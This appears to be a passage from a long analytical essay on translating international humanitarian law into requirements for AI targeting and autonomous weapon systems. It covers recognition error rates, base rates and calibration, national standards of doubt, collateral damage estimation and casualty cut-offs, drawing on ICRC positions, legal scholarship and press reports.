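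*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead sorts whole fields of law, placing tax, financial regulation and data protection among those that suit code, and constitutional interpretation among those that do not. This is a reasonable guide to where to start, but most fields contain both kinds of condition. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator, a deadline that software can check, but it also requires "appropriate" security, which takes judgement to assess. Marking each condition separately stops the team from treating the security duty as if it could be checked in the same way as the deadline.

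### Four ways to treat an evaluative condition

The simplest approach is to set a fixed threshold. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) note in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that red-light cameras often allow drivers a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Foretellix's software for testing driverless vehicles also uses a threshold. According to its product manual, *Speed Limit Violation*, a violation begins when a vehicle's speed exceeds the limit multiplied by a factor the user chooses. With a factor of 1.1, a vehicle in a 50 km/h zone commits a violation above 55 km/h. The violation ends only when the speed falls a set amount below that threshold, so a vehicle hovering around 55 km/h does not register a new violation every few seconds. These rules settle two of the questions that divided the West Point programmers, but whoever sets the numbers is still making a legal choice.

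A threshold is easy to test and treats like cases alike, but the number it measures may not be the legally relevant one. The recognition software may give a 97% confidence score that a vehicle is a pick-up truck of a model the enemy army uses, but this does not show what the truck is doing today. Most and perhaps all of the legal experts at the workshop reported by Bruun and colleagues accepted that developers might encode "doubt" in a weapon, but only as a fail-safe on top of human judgement. In practice, a low score would stop the system from nominating a vehicle, but a high score would not be enough to justify an attack.

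The team could instead use a list of weighted factors. Suppose the camera software gives a vehicle six points for a mounted weapon, three for having left an enemy depot within the past hour and three for following a military vehicle, and nominates any vehicle that scores at least six. This uses more of the context than a single threshold. But a baker's van that has just delivered bread to the depot and is stuck behind a troop carrier also scores six. Someone has to choose the weights, and small signs can add up to a conclusion that none of them supports. The team can reduce this danger by making some factors decisive, for example by blocking the nomination of any vehicle with a red cross on its roof. The weights are harder to defend when they represent values. Some of the workshop's experts pointed out that users would have to be willing to quantify how much each factor matters to them.

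A narrower rule avoids the unsettled cases by forbidding the system to act in them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* recommends such a rule for a future treaty, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A warship's status is much more stable than that of a requisitioned lorry. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way.

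An armed force that restricts the system to tanks and armoured carriers gives up some lawful attacks. If 8 of the 20 military vehicles on the road each day are unmarked pick-up trucks, the system will ignore all 8. A commander may accept this if people can find the trucks by other means. People still have to make some judgements under the narrower rule, because the tank outside the museum is also military by nature.

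Finally, the team can refer the condition to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that any provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker. Hartzog and his co-authors argue more generally that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep or increase human involvement at another, because legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that police would enforce them imperfectly and with some leniency. A town with automatic cameras, for example, might have an officer review the pictures before it fines anyone.

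Referring cases to people takes time. If the camera software refers 100 vehicles a day and an operator spends five minutes on each, the work takes more than eight hours. Different officers may also judge the same case differently. The team must still write a requirement, because the software needs a rule for which cases to refer. If that rule is a 95% confidence score, the team is again relying on a threshold, and nobody reviews the mistakes that score above it.

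Teams can combine the treatments. For the farm lorry, part of the record might look like this:

| Condition | Kind | Treatment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry is carrying ammunition | Factual | Test the software and its operators on lorries with known loads | Test director |
| Its use makes an "effective contribution to military action" | Evaluative | Narrower rule that counts only the transport of weapons, ammunition and troops | Defence ministry, on legal advice |
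| There is "doubt" about its use | Evaluative | Fixed score below which the software never nominates; an operator judges the rest | Commander, on legal advice |

### Who may choose

In ordinary legal practice, a legislature writes a rule, officials apply it and a court can correct them. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who warns that writing law as code may "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". A programmer who chooses the threshold for "doubt" is partly enacting, interpreting and applying the rule. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) reports a related argument by a scholar named Diver that people must establish a coded rule's legitimacy while they design it, because they have little scope to reinterpret the code afterwards. A program will keep comparing the score with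 95 even in an unusual case where an official could read "reasonable" more generously.

The paper on the speed-limit experiment similarly warns governments against leaving outside contractors to code laws, because small details in the code needed a decision from someone with rule-making authority. In an armed force, a contractor's engineer may propose the threshold for "doubt", but an official or commander who is responsible for the attacks should adopt it. A court may later reject that person's reading, so the record should also include the readings that the team considered and rejected, with the cases on which they differ. If a court or a new legal adviser takes another view, the team can then find which requirements to change.

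A lawyer's approval of the finished code is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on turning the General Data Protection Regulation into logical formulas, observe that legal experts have to validate such formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language designed for law, describes a study in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and then read code for a piece of US tax law. The researchers had planted an error in the code. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law specified, but only two of them found the error.

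The researchers considered this very encouraging after so little training, but five of the seven lawyers approved faulty code, which matters more to anyone relying on the certificate. Lawyers who know the subject may do better, since these were working with a foreign country's tax law. A safer method is to ask the lawyer to decide concrete cases, such as the empty lorry returning to the depot, and then check whether the code gives the same answers.

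### Whether a system can comply with IHL

The four treatments assume that an armed force may settle at least some legal questions in advance and leave their application to software. The ICRC rejects this assumption for the most important question, whether an attack is lawful. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must make this legal judgment and cannot delegate it. On this view, a requirement that an autonomous weapon "comply with proportionality" describes something no machine can do, however well it performs in tests.

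One reason is that IHL places its duties on people, and a machine cannot be held responsible for a violation. The ICRC's more important reason is that people have to interpret situations in context, and no target profile can list all the signs that matter. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war to sell them for profit keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so. A sensor may record the same movements in both cases. States also disagree about whether a white flag means that soldiers are surrendering or only that they want to talk.

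This is harder because a person's status can change within seconds and the user does not choose each target. The ICRC therefore says that before switching the weapon on, the user must assess every strike it could make across the whole area and period of its operation. This is feasible only under tight limits on targets, places and times.

According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom, by contrast, hold that the rules on attacks allow people to rely heavily on autonomous functions, provided that decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. In their view, a commander may exercise judgement well before the weapon engages a target, if the technology and the circumstances allow it. Some states and experts also see no legal obstacle to software that computes elements of military advantage or expected civilian loss, and say it could improve compliance,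 for instance by showing a commander what information about a target is missing.

This view is attractive because civilians need attackers to avoid hitting them, whether a person or a program identifies them. If a system mistook civilians for fighters half as often as soldiers did in the same conditions, insisting on the soldiers' judgement would kill more civilians. Defenders of the ICRC's position can reply that a low average error rate does not show that the next strike is lawful, especially in a situation the tests left out. They can also point out that testers have no agreed correct answers for scoring a judgement that harm is "excessive", although the same is true when a commander makes that judgement.

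The more defensible reading is that IHL judges the decision to use a system, not only the results, but does not prescribe how much of the analysis a person must do unaided. Charles Trumbull, a US State Department lawyer writing in his personal capacity, defends the use of autonomous weapons under existing law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, he thinks legality depends on whether a person's decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, rather than on its effects. The proportionality rule fits this account because it requires comparing forecasts. On this reading, test results matter because they show what the commander could reasonably expect.

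Trumbull admits that this standard is hard to apply. Autonomous weapons may act unpredictably after launch, which weakens the connection between the commander's decision and the strike. The relevant knowledge is also spread among programmers, testers, intelligence units and the weapon's own sensors. And armed forces have too little experience with these weapons to know what a reasonable commander would do with one. He suggests they develop professional norms and rules of engagement, which could eventually provide a standard of comparison. Until they do, a commander cannot be sure that a good test report makes the decision to use the weapon reasonable.

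Part of the disagreement is over whether the limits are technical or legal. Bruun and colleagues found that some workshop participants attributed the present limits to technology. If they are right, better software could take over more of the assessment, and it makes sense to specify how well it must perform. If the limits are legal, no error rate is low enough for software to take over, and the requirements should instead ensure that a person has the information and time to decide.

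The ICRC's paper excludes decision-support systems such as the cameras over the road, but its restrictions would apply to the version that uses an armed drone without an operator. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate such a weapon against a type of military vehicle if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. On that reading, with 980 civilian vehicles passing each day, using the drone on that road would be unlawful unless the armed force could show that none of them was likely to trigger it. On the American and British reading, a commander might still be allowed to use it, depending on the test results, the expected civilian harm and the limits placed on the operation.

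## Distinction: requirements for recognising lawful targets

For distinction, the obvious requirement is that the software for the cameras over the road recognise military vehicles. No software does this perfectly, so the requirement has to state which mistakes are tolerable and how many. Whichever reading of IHL an armed force adopts, it needs to know how often its software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

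### Measuring recognition errors

Testers can describe the software's performance with three figures:

- The detection rate is the share of lawful targets that the system nominates.
- The false alarm rate is the share of everything else that it nominates.
- Precision is the share of its nominations that are correct.

Suppose a company offers a sensitive version of the software, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Each day it nominates 19 of the 20 military vehicles that use the road and 49 (5%) of the 980 civilian vehicles. The operator receives 68 nominations a day, and only about 28% of them are correct.

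The company also has a cautious version, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day, this version nominates 16 military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle, so about 94% of its nominations are correct, but it misses 4 military vehicles.

The eager version does so badly because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, and a small share of a large number can exceed a large share of a small one. Precision depends on this mix of traffic as well as on the software:

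precision = (detection rate × military vehicles) ÷ (detection rate × military vehicles + false alarm rate × civilian vehicles)

| Vehicles per day | Precision, eager version | Precision, cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 military, 500 civilian | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 28% | 94% |
| 2 military, 998 civilian | 4% | 62% |

A developer who tests the eager version on a range with equal numbers of tanks and tractors can truthfully report 95% precision, even though most of its nominations on the real road would be wrong. Precision can also fall after approval without any change to the software, for instance if the enemy moves most of its convoys to another route. The requirement should therefore specify both error rates and treat the mix of traffic as an operating condition. It might set a maximum false alarm rate of 0.1% and a minimum detection rate of 80%, on roads where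 at least 2% of the vehicles are military. Verifying a false alarm rate that low requires testing on thousands of civilian vehicles.

The two kinds of mistake differ in legal weight. Distinction does not require anyone to attack every lawful target, so a missed troop carrier is mainly a military problem. If the system nominates a school bus and the operator fails to notice the mistake, it could lead to an attack on civilians. This difference favours the cautious version, although a commander who keeps missing convoys may turn to a less precise weapon.

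An overall rate also does not show which civilians bear the risk. Suppose the cautious version's one false alarm a day is always the same olive-green tanker, which takes water to a village. The false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but the tanker's driver is in danger every day. If the false alarms fell on vehicles at random, each driver would face a chance of about one in a thousand per trip. Engineers can set separate limits only for the kinds of vehicle they have thought of, such as ambulances, buses and tankers.

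### Published error rates

Armed forces publish few error rates. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that many details of new military systems are classified or only partly public. They also mention Clearview AI, which has offered Ukraine its face recognition software and claims to have 2 billion images from Russian social media. The software's reliability remains unclear. Officials and journalists have made some figures for other systems public.

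*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental US program for recognising missiles. The program did well with a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. With another sensor, viewing several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson. The program's own estimate of its accuracy was nevertheless 90%.

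Project Maven is a US military program that finds objects in drone and satellite images. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, Bloomberg, 2024) reports that people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%.

Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine that a check of several hundred cases had found Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups, to be about 90% accurate. His sources were anonymous intelligence officers, who also said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 mistakes. In a population of roughly two million, that is a false alarm rate below 0.2%, which would look excellent in a test report.

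These figures measure different things. Maven's 60% resembles a detection rate, which does not measure how many tractors the program mistook for tanks. Lavender's 90% is its precision, so it does not account for fighters the system missed. All of the figures predate the current generation of AI models, so they are poor guides to what a system bought in 2026 can do. The drops in snow and at an unfamiliar angle are more useful, because they show that a rate measured in one set of conditions may mean little in another.

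### How many errors the law allows

IHL sets no acceptable error rate. It prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and the ICRC considers reliability and accuracy critical to complying with that rule. It says performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor detects the features in the profile, whether the software responds to them correctly and whether the munition hits the selected target. Engineers can measure the last three, but the ICRC sets no figure for any of them. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three will work together only about 86% of the time.

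*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against their critics, proposes that a weapon aimed at uniformed soldiers should recognise enemy uniforms about as well as a human combatant could in a similar situation. It maintains that machines can already do this. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) describes some proponents' argument that autonomous weapons could outperform human-operated ones and cause less harm to civilians.

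Testers can measure software against human performance, but they have to decide which humans to use. Suppose an operator who watches the road on video mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, while soldiers at a roadblock, who can look under tarpaulins, mistake only 0.1%. The soldiers may have to meet a higher legal standard. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they acted, a principle that comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Software that is only as accurate as the operator may therefore not be good enough where the armed force could easily set up a roadblock.

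Equal error rates can also produce very different numbers of errors. A soldier who checks 50 civilian vehicles a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes about one mistake every two days. Software with the same error rate that checks all 980 civilian vehicles makes about ten mistakes a day.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also argues that a weapon may perform worse than a person and still be lawful to use in some circumstances. Its example is an autonomous anti-tank weapon that may mistakenly attack some of the heavy construction vehicles in the area. This does not make the weapon itself unlawful, and a particular use may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. On the ICRC's stricter reading, an attack with such foreseeable mistakes would be indiscriminate.

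The article's argument is flawed because it weighs mistaken targets as if they were bystanders. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed at military objectives, so attackers must verify the target before they weigh incidental harm. A bulldozer that the weapon misidentifies as a tank is the target of the strike, not a nearby object. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but they need not succeed, so one mistaken strike does not prove a violation. But an attacker who expects some bulldozers among the targets should first have to show that no feasible check would have excluded them.

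An error rate may not answer the legal question, because it describes a group of vehicles and an attack hits only one. Bruun and colleagues report a dispute over how specific a "specific military objective" has to be when a weapon works from a target profile. Some argue that the objective can be a class of targets. If so, a low error rate for that class comes close to showing that the weapon is directed at a military objective.

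Sari likewise argues that classifying a type of object as a military objective does not fulfil the duty to verify a particular target. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not settle whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. In 2009, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal also refused to accept the character of a whole zone as proof that the attacks in it were lawful.

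Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the earlier steps. Error rates help with assessing reliability, but they do not show that a lorry carrying troops is a military objective, or that the lorry now leaving a petrol station is the one nominated as a target from camera footage ten minutes earlier.

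### Turning doubt into a threshold

Before engineers can put the presumptions of civilian status into software, someone has to decide how much doubt triggers them. Sari collects the standards that states and the ICRC have used:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information even if the doubt is slight |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
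| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers have rejected the ICRC's strict standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Of the other standards, only Norway's translates directly into a numerical requirement, a probability above 50%. If the operator had only the nomination to rely on, the eager version's nominations would fail this standard, because only 28% of them are correct. The cautious version's would pass, because 94% are correct. Lawyers would have to decide whether 94% also meets the "reasonable certainty" standard, which doesn't specify a number.

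Sari considers the search for one fixed threshold misconceived. In his view, the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. Engineers could represent this with a formula. Let A be the value of hitting a lawful target and H the harm of hitting a civilian one by mistake. If p is the probability that the target is lawful, the expected benefit of a strike exceeds its expected harm when

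p × A > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (A + H).

The threshold is 90% if a mistake is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold now varies with the circumstances, as Sari wants, but someone has to supply the ratio of H to A, and IHL does not specify one. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for a better view, which is often the right response to doubt.

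Once the armed force has a threshold, the software needs a probability to compare with it. The classifier's confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, can serve as that probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, 95% of the vehicles with a score of 0.95 should be military. Scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and the US Air Force's missile program had an accuracy of only 25% when its confidence was 90%.

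A classifier whose scores were accurate in tests may still give misleading scores on the road. Suppose its developers calibrated it on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. On that mix, a score of 0.95 means the odds that a vehicle is military are 19 to 1. The odds before considering the vehicle's appearance were 1 to 1, so its appearance multiplied them by 19. On the road, the odds before considering appearance are only 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 19 gives 19 to 49, or a probability of 28%.

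To be 95% sure on this road, the software would need a score of about 0.999. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the mix of traffic, but they have to repeat the correction when the mix changes. The correction does not help if the vehicles look different from those in the tests. If the enemy paints its lorries white, for example, both the original and corrected scores may be wrong.

Even a calibrated score is only the probability that a vehicle matches a training label such as "army lorry", not the probability that it is a lawful target.

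### What sensors can and cannot show

How much a sensor can contribute depends on why the person or object would be a lawful target, or protected from attack.

| Legal status | What a sensor might show | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Object military by nature | The shape or radar signature of a tank | Whether destroying it offers an advantage now |
| Object military by use | Soldiers boarding a bus | Whether they will still be on it when the strike lands |
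| Object military by location or purpose | A hill or a bridge | What the enemy plans to do there |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | A person with a rifle | Why they have it and whether they are taking part now |
| Combatant who is surrendering | Raised hands or a white flag | What a less familiar gesture means |
| Combatant incapacitated by wounds | A person lying still | Whether they are unconscious or taking cover |

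For objects that are military by use, sharper images may not reduce the error rate much. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. Testers could film both groups, but if the trucks look identical, a classifier cannot reliably distinguish them from the images alone. It would need other information, such as who got into the truck and where it has been since.

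The armed force has to work out what the enemy intends to do with an object to decide whether it is military by purpose. The object's appearance may not show this, since a bridge can look the same before and after enemy troops decide to cross it.

Recognising people as lawful targets is harder still. In *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article, argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with their clothing, gestures, height and location. A shepherd, for example, may carry a rifle to protect his flock. The group also warns that some targeting categories reduce the protection of civilian men of "military age". Sari notes that the US manual treats being a male of that age as insufficient grounds for attack. A requirement writer could ask for separate false alarm rates for men, women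 and children, which would show whether the software treats young men as fighters by default, but not whether any particular young man was fighting.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a good case that recognising surrender does not require machines to read minds. Additional Protocol I protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so attackers only have to recognise the expression. Soldiers can surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, aircraft by waggling their wings and ships by lowering their flags. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and some platforms already do.

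The ICRC argues that there is no single agreed sign of surrender and that a gesture's meaning often depends on context. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Engineers can write a requirement to recognise raised hands and measure the detection rate, but they cannot list every way a frightened or injured person might try to surrender.

Missed detections are the dangerous errors in this case. If 40 soldiers raise their hands and the software recognises the gesture 95% of the time, it will miss 2 of them on average, and the weapon may then attack people whom the law protects. In the road example, the same 95% recognition rate meant only that one military vehicle escaped.

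A similar dispute concerns wounded soldiers. The Protocol protects those who "should be recognized" as unable to defend themselves because of their wounds, but a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the duty to recognise protected soldiers depends on the information available. Soldiers clearing a trench can hear screams and see injuries that a helicopter crew cannot, so the law requires less of the crew.

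If designers applied this argument to autonomous weapons without qualification, it would favour poor sensors, because a weapon that detected little would have almost nothing to recognise. The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon should limit this problem, since the armed force may be able to use one with better sensors. The ICRC also warns that using weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity may violate the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). It considers the danger greatest when such weapons attack in swarms or in large numbers.

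The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In December 2026, shortly after states had again failed to agree on negotiations, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for such a ban.

### Limiting targets to objects military by nature

The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may target to those that are military by nature, because their status is more stable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but has returned to purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes it. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell from civilian ones. For example, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a particular military submarine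 is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

The limit makes distinction much easier to test. Testers can establish in advance whether an image shows a tank, so they can label thousands of images and count the software's mistakes. But an image often doesn't show whether the enemy is currently using a bus. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes attacks on military equipment in wars between regular armies as largely an exercise in object recognition. Although it sees no need for a blanket ban, it treats conflicts in which fighters blend in with civilians as a separate and harder case.

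The wording of the limit matters to engineers. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS told states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", without adding "by nature". The ICRC cites this as an earlier version of its own limit, but an engineer could reasonably take "military objects" to include a farm lorry borrowed by the army. The July 2026 draft dropped the restriction. The ICRC complained that this significantly weakened the text and proposed adding that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature".

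One objection is that the limit goes beyond the law. Article 52(2) allows attacks on objects that are military by location, purpose or use, and a treaty with this limit would bar autonomous weapons from attacking them. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes similar resistance at the March 2026 talks, where some delegations opposed certain concepts, especially on human control, because existing IHL texts do not contain them. The ICRC replied that the new text should restate the law and also add measures for the particular problems of autonomous weapons. An armed force can adopt the limit as its own requirement without waiting for a treaty.

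The limit may greatly reduce military effectiveness. If the limit excludes the 8 unmarked pick-up trucks, software with an 80% detection rate finds about 10 of the other 12 military vehicles, or half of all the lawful targets. An enemy who learns of the limit may also move more troops in civilian vehicles, which would put civilian drivers at greater risk from any weapons that still attack such vehicles.

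The limit also doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The ICRC accepts that even these objects have to meet both parts of the legal definition at the time of the strike, and destroying a burnt-out tank beside the road may offer no military advantage. Engineers could train the software to recognise burnt-out tanks, but it would also have to deal with working tanks that their crews have abandoned.

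Finally, the software can still make recognition errors under this limit. "By nature" describes a class of objects, and the software still has to classify each object correctly, as Sari's example of the rocket launcher and the lorry shows. If the armed force limited the eager version to the 12 tanks and armoured carriers but its false alarm rate stayed at 5%, it would nominate about 11 of them and still nominate 49 civilian vehicles, so its precision would fall from 28% to 19%. The false alarm rate should improve, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks, but testers would have to measure it again to find out by how much.

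## Proportionality and precautions: separating estimates from judgement

An attack on a correctly identified military vehicle may still be unlawful because of the people near it. Suppose cameras show an army truck full of shells stopping beside a farmhouse. The software correctly identifies the truck as military and nominates it as a target. The operator still has to find out who is in the house, and the commander has to decide whether the harm to them would be excessive.

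### The three parts of the rule

The proportionality rule combines two forecasts with a judgement. In this case, an intelligence officer expects the strike to kill four people in the house. An artillery officer expects the loss of the shells to silence an enemy gun battery for six hours. The commander then has to decide whether four deaths are excessive in relation to six hours without shelling.

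| Part of the rule | In the example | What a test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian harm | Four deaths | Whether forecasts of this kind match the deaths that follow |
| Anticipated military advantage | Six hours without shelling | Whether such strikes usually have the predicted effect, but not what the effect is worth |
| Whether the harm is excessive | Four deaths against six hours | Whether the commander considered the relevant facts, but not whether the answer is correct |

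Military advantage is harder to test than civilian harm. INSS's *Proportionality in Warfare* (2023), from an Israeli research institute, explains that the commander should compare the attack's expected results with what would happen without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes. If the battery stays silent, the strike may have worked, or the gunners may have planned to move that day anyway. Even an accurate forecast of six hours of silence does not settle its military value, which would be high if troops had to cross the road that afternoon and very low if a ceasefire started at noon.

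INSS says decision-makers are responsible for finding out, as far as possible, how much civilian harm is likely. A commander who relies on a forecasting tool that nobody has checked may have trouble showing that they met this responsibility.

### How US forces estimate civilian harm

US forces forecast harm with a standard method called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets it out in detail. Newer editions have replaced that text, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites one from July 2024. The 2015 edition still shows how the method works in general. It centres on five questions:

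1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to make the decision?

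Analysts work through up to five levels. At the early levels, they look up a radius in a table of weapon effects and draw a hazard area around the target. If the area contains no house or other object of concern, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which generally allows a smaller radius but restricts the attack more. Level 1 uses one radius for almost every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. At level 4, bombs normally have to explode inside the target building or underground, so that the walls or soil absorb the fragments.

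The radius allows for errors in aiming and in locating the target. If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aiming point and 90% of target locations are accurate to within 8 metres, the method combines the two errors as √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. It then adds the reach of the explosion.

At the first three levels, a "low" estimate means that a person standing in the open has a less than 10% chance of suffering serious wounds. Engineers can test whether a weapon meets that threshold at a given distance, but somebody had to decide that 10% was acceptable.

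Analysts estimate casualties only at level 5, which they use if the earlier levels do not produce a low estimate or if the target needs special treatment, for example because it also serves civilians. They calculate each affected building's floor area and look up in a table how many people such a building usually holds per 1,000 square feet at that time of day. If the farmhouse has 2,000 square feet and the table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night, the analysts expect six people inside. If they expect the weapon to kill or injure half of them, the estimate is three casualties. When soldiers have better information about who is in the house, the analysts use that instead of the table.

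The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that estimating collateral damage is "not an exact science" and that nobody should present the result as a precise casualty count. Doctrine from France's joint military centre for concepts and doctrine (CICDE, 2014) treats the estimate as a decision-support tool, not as a restrictive framework.

### What the estimate leaves out

The 2015 method assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from a weapons store, and civilians whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as people in passing cars. On the invented road, 980 civilian vehicles pass each day, about one every 90 seconds. An analyst might treat each driver as unpredictable and leave them all out, even though the traffic as a whole is regular. Analysts are supposed to include predictable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic, so the armed force should decide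 in advance whether the traffic on its road counts as predictable. The cameras could supply the hourly counts.

An airstrike in Mosul shows how much these gaps can matter. According to Defense Daily, a US bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building in the city on 17 March 2017. The US military said the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike if he had known.

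The estimate also assumes that the target has been correctly identified. A footnote in the 2015 instruction states that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, so even a perfect casualty estimate would miss their most common cause. Testers therefore have to report recognition errors separately from errors in the harm forecast, because in a single accuracy figure, good casualty estimates could hide poor recognition.

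### Casualty cut-offs

A casualty cut-off is the largest number of civilian casualties that a decision-maker has authority to risk in one strike. Adams (2017) describes it as part of the US targeting procedure. Under the 2015 instruction, a target was "sensitive" if estimated casualties exceeded the cut-off, and the decision then normally went to higher command.

The cut-off determines who can approve an attack, but an estimate below it doesn't make the attack lawful. With a cut-off of five, a colonel could have authority over a strike expected to kill four people, but the strike would still be unlawful if it would destroy only a nearly worthless truck. A strike expected to kill eight might be lawful if it stopped a missile launch against a city. Graham (2018) rejects the charge that using a cut-off is a war crime, but argues that commanders must apply it "neither presumptively nor conclusively".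 A screen that turns green whenever the estimate is below the cut-off would encourage commanders to assume the strike is lawful. The words "within your authority" would be more accurate.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the US cut-off grew out of a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. A military lawyer at headquarters stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance, so that lawyers could not stop such a strike if the estimated casualties were below it.

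Armed forces rarely publish their cut-offs, but officers have described some to journalists. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

| Force and period | Civilian deaths or casualties an officer could risk per strike | Reported by |
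|---|---|---|
| United States, Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| United States, much of the Obama administration | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Israel, earlier conflicts with Hamas | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Israel, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| Israel, a few strikes on Hamas leaders | More than 100, with approval from senior generals or sometimes politicians | Kingsley |

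In November 2023, Israel halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and cited Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians.

A limit per strike does not limit the total risk to civilians, since a hundred strikes that each risk 20 deaths together risk 2,000. On 8 October 2023, according to Kingsley, an Israeli order capped at 500 a day the number of civilians that all strikes in Gaza could endanger. The military removed the cap two days later. Military officials described it as a precaution to limit the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, warned that officers could mistake it for a quota.

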